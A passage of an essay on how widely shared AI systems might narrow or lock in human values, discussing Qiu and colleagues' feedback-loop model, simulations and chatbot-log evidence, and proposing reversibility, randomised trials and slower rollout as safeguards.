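Everyone eventually reaches the truth below that threshold, but above it the echo grows faster than the fresh evidence. With one AI and 100 people, two weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross it. With one AI and one person, the product of the weights must be above 1, so at least one of the two has to trust the other more than itself. In the model, an AI that many people share needs much less trust to lock in an error than a private one.

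Lock-in is not certain, even with a billion users. Qiu and colleagues note that people give less weight to each voice as a group grows, so a poll of five million may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. The model also leaves out other forces against lock-in, such as fact-checking and what AI systems learn without relying on human opinion. It assumes that there is a true answer, so a moral realist could apply it directly to moral beliefs. For an anti-realist, it instead describes people growing more confident without any new reason to be.

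Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline will be good for young people. The same model played an adviser who read everyone's opinions, summarised them and sent the summary back. On all four topics, opinions started out varied and converged near one extreme. But the simulated people were copies of one language model with instructions on how far to trust the adviser, and real people are more stubborn.

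Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence of the loop in nearly 838,000 real conversations that about 167,000 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' own messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop existed, variety should fall over time and start falling faster whenever a new version, trained on newer human data, replaced the old one.

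Variety in moral, political and religious concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. By the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes with enough data, though some other measures did not confirm this for one of the three. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

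Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. People may have found new uses for each new version. Someone can also write about fewer subjects without holding fewer values. Ruth might talk to her chatbot only about sleep and still care about her sister. The loop is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it has locked in anyone's values.

### Keeping a way back

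Almost everyone in this dispute has a reason to dislike lock-in. Realists think people may be wrong about morality and need to be able to correct themselves, and anti-realists can want the same freedom for their own later selves. This suggests a standard for when the other standards conflict. A change in a society's values is less worrying if people can still encounter the old values, compare them with the new ones, and go back. This standard applies to a whole society Ammann's view that individuals should be able to redirect their own change.

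The standard doesn't require people to agree on whether Ruth's country was better at 60% or at 45%, but it does require more than an archive. Lena could learn what the volunteers believed from old leaflets, but she would understand it much better after a Saturday at a shelter with people who still believe it. To compare the two outlooks fairly, she would need some advice from a source other than the tutor that raised her. A single volunteer can't reopen a shelter whose building has become a gym, so going back takes more than one person's decision.

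The decline in the moral-AI model does badly on this test. If everyone gave up the moral agent after cooperators had fallen to a sixth of the population, everyone would cheat and earn the same, so nothing would make cooperators more common again. The town that stopped caring about privacy has a better chance, because its people could switch off the assistants at dinner, although they couldn't take back what a company had already learned from listening to them.

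Reversibility can't be the only thing that matters. Most people are glad that it would be very hard to bring back slavery, and nobody should preserve it on a small scale so that children can compare it with freedom. The more justifiably confident people are that a change was an improvement, the less they need to be able to reverse it. But judging that a change was an improvement requires a standard for which values are better, and the appeal to reversibility was supposed to avoid relying on one. That appeal works best where informed people still disagree, as they do about how much someone owes to strangers.

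### Checking before everyone has changed

A society that wanted to be able to reverse a change in its values could start by leaving some people unexposed to AI's influence. Qiu and colleagues recommend randomised trials, and say that companies with their own chatbots are well placed to run them. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users. If schools in a randomly chosen half of a country's districts waited ten years before using AI tutors, researchers could compare Lena with girls who grew up without one.

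The comparison would soon become less reliable, because children in the waiting districts would have friends and cousins who used the tutors, and the same films and songs would reach them all. Groups that avoid AI by choice, such as strict religious communities, are easier to find, but their values were already unusual. Even a perfect trial would show only how much the tutors had changed the children's values, not whether the change was good.

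Before the tutors arrive, parents and teachers could also write down which changes in the children they would welcome, which they would regret, and why. The reasons matter because someone can check later whether they still hold. A parent who writes "I'd be sorry if she stopped helping neighbours, because old Mr Hale has nobody else" has recorded a checkable fact about Mr Hale as well as a preference. A written record would also avoid relying on what people say later, when they tend to defend opinions they never held and misremember how good people used to be. But a record from Martin's town might consist mostly of contempt for immigrants.

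Slower rollout would help with both checks. If districts adopted the tutors in turn, the later ones would serve as comparison groups for a while, and everyone would have longer to notice problems. Competition is the main difficulty. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people and institutions that hold back will lose ground to those that don't, and that staying out will become harder as more of social life runs through AI. Delay would also hurt the children who wait if the tutors teach mathematics well, because a ten-year delay would deprive them of that help for most of their schooling.

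Each of these checks works only if somebody wants to use it. The people who decide whether to go back will already have changed, and the records of their old values may amuse them as old etiquette books amuse people now. A country can maintain its shelters, trials and archives and never consider returning. That might mean the new values are better, or equally that contented people don't look for alternatives. An outsider could tell which only by finding out whether people had seriously compared the old values with the new, for instance by checking whether they can still explain what the old volunteers cared about.

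Keeping options open also favours some values over others. It suits people who see their values as choices they may revise much better than it suits a monk who has vowed to stay for life, because part of what he values is having given up the alternative. If a government required his monastery to offer every novice a yearly trial of life outside, it would be changing the vow to protect the novice's freedom to leave. Many people would accept that for a novice of eighteen, but fewer would for a monk of sixty.
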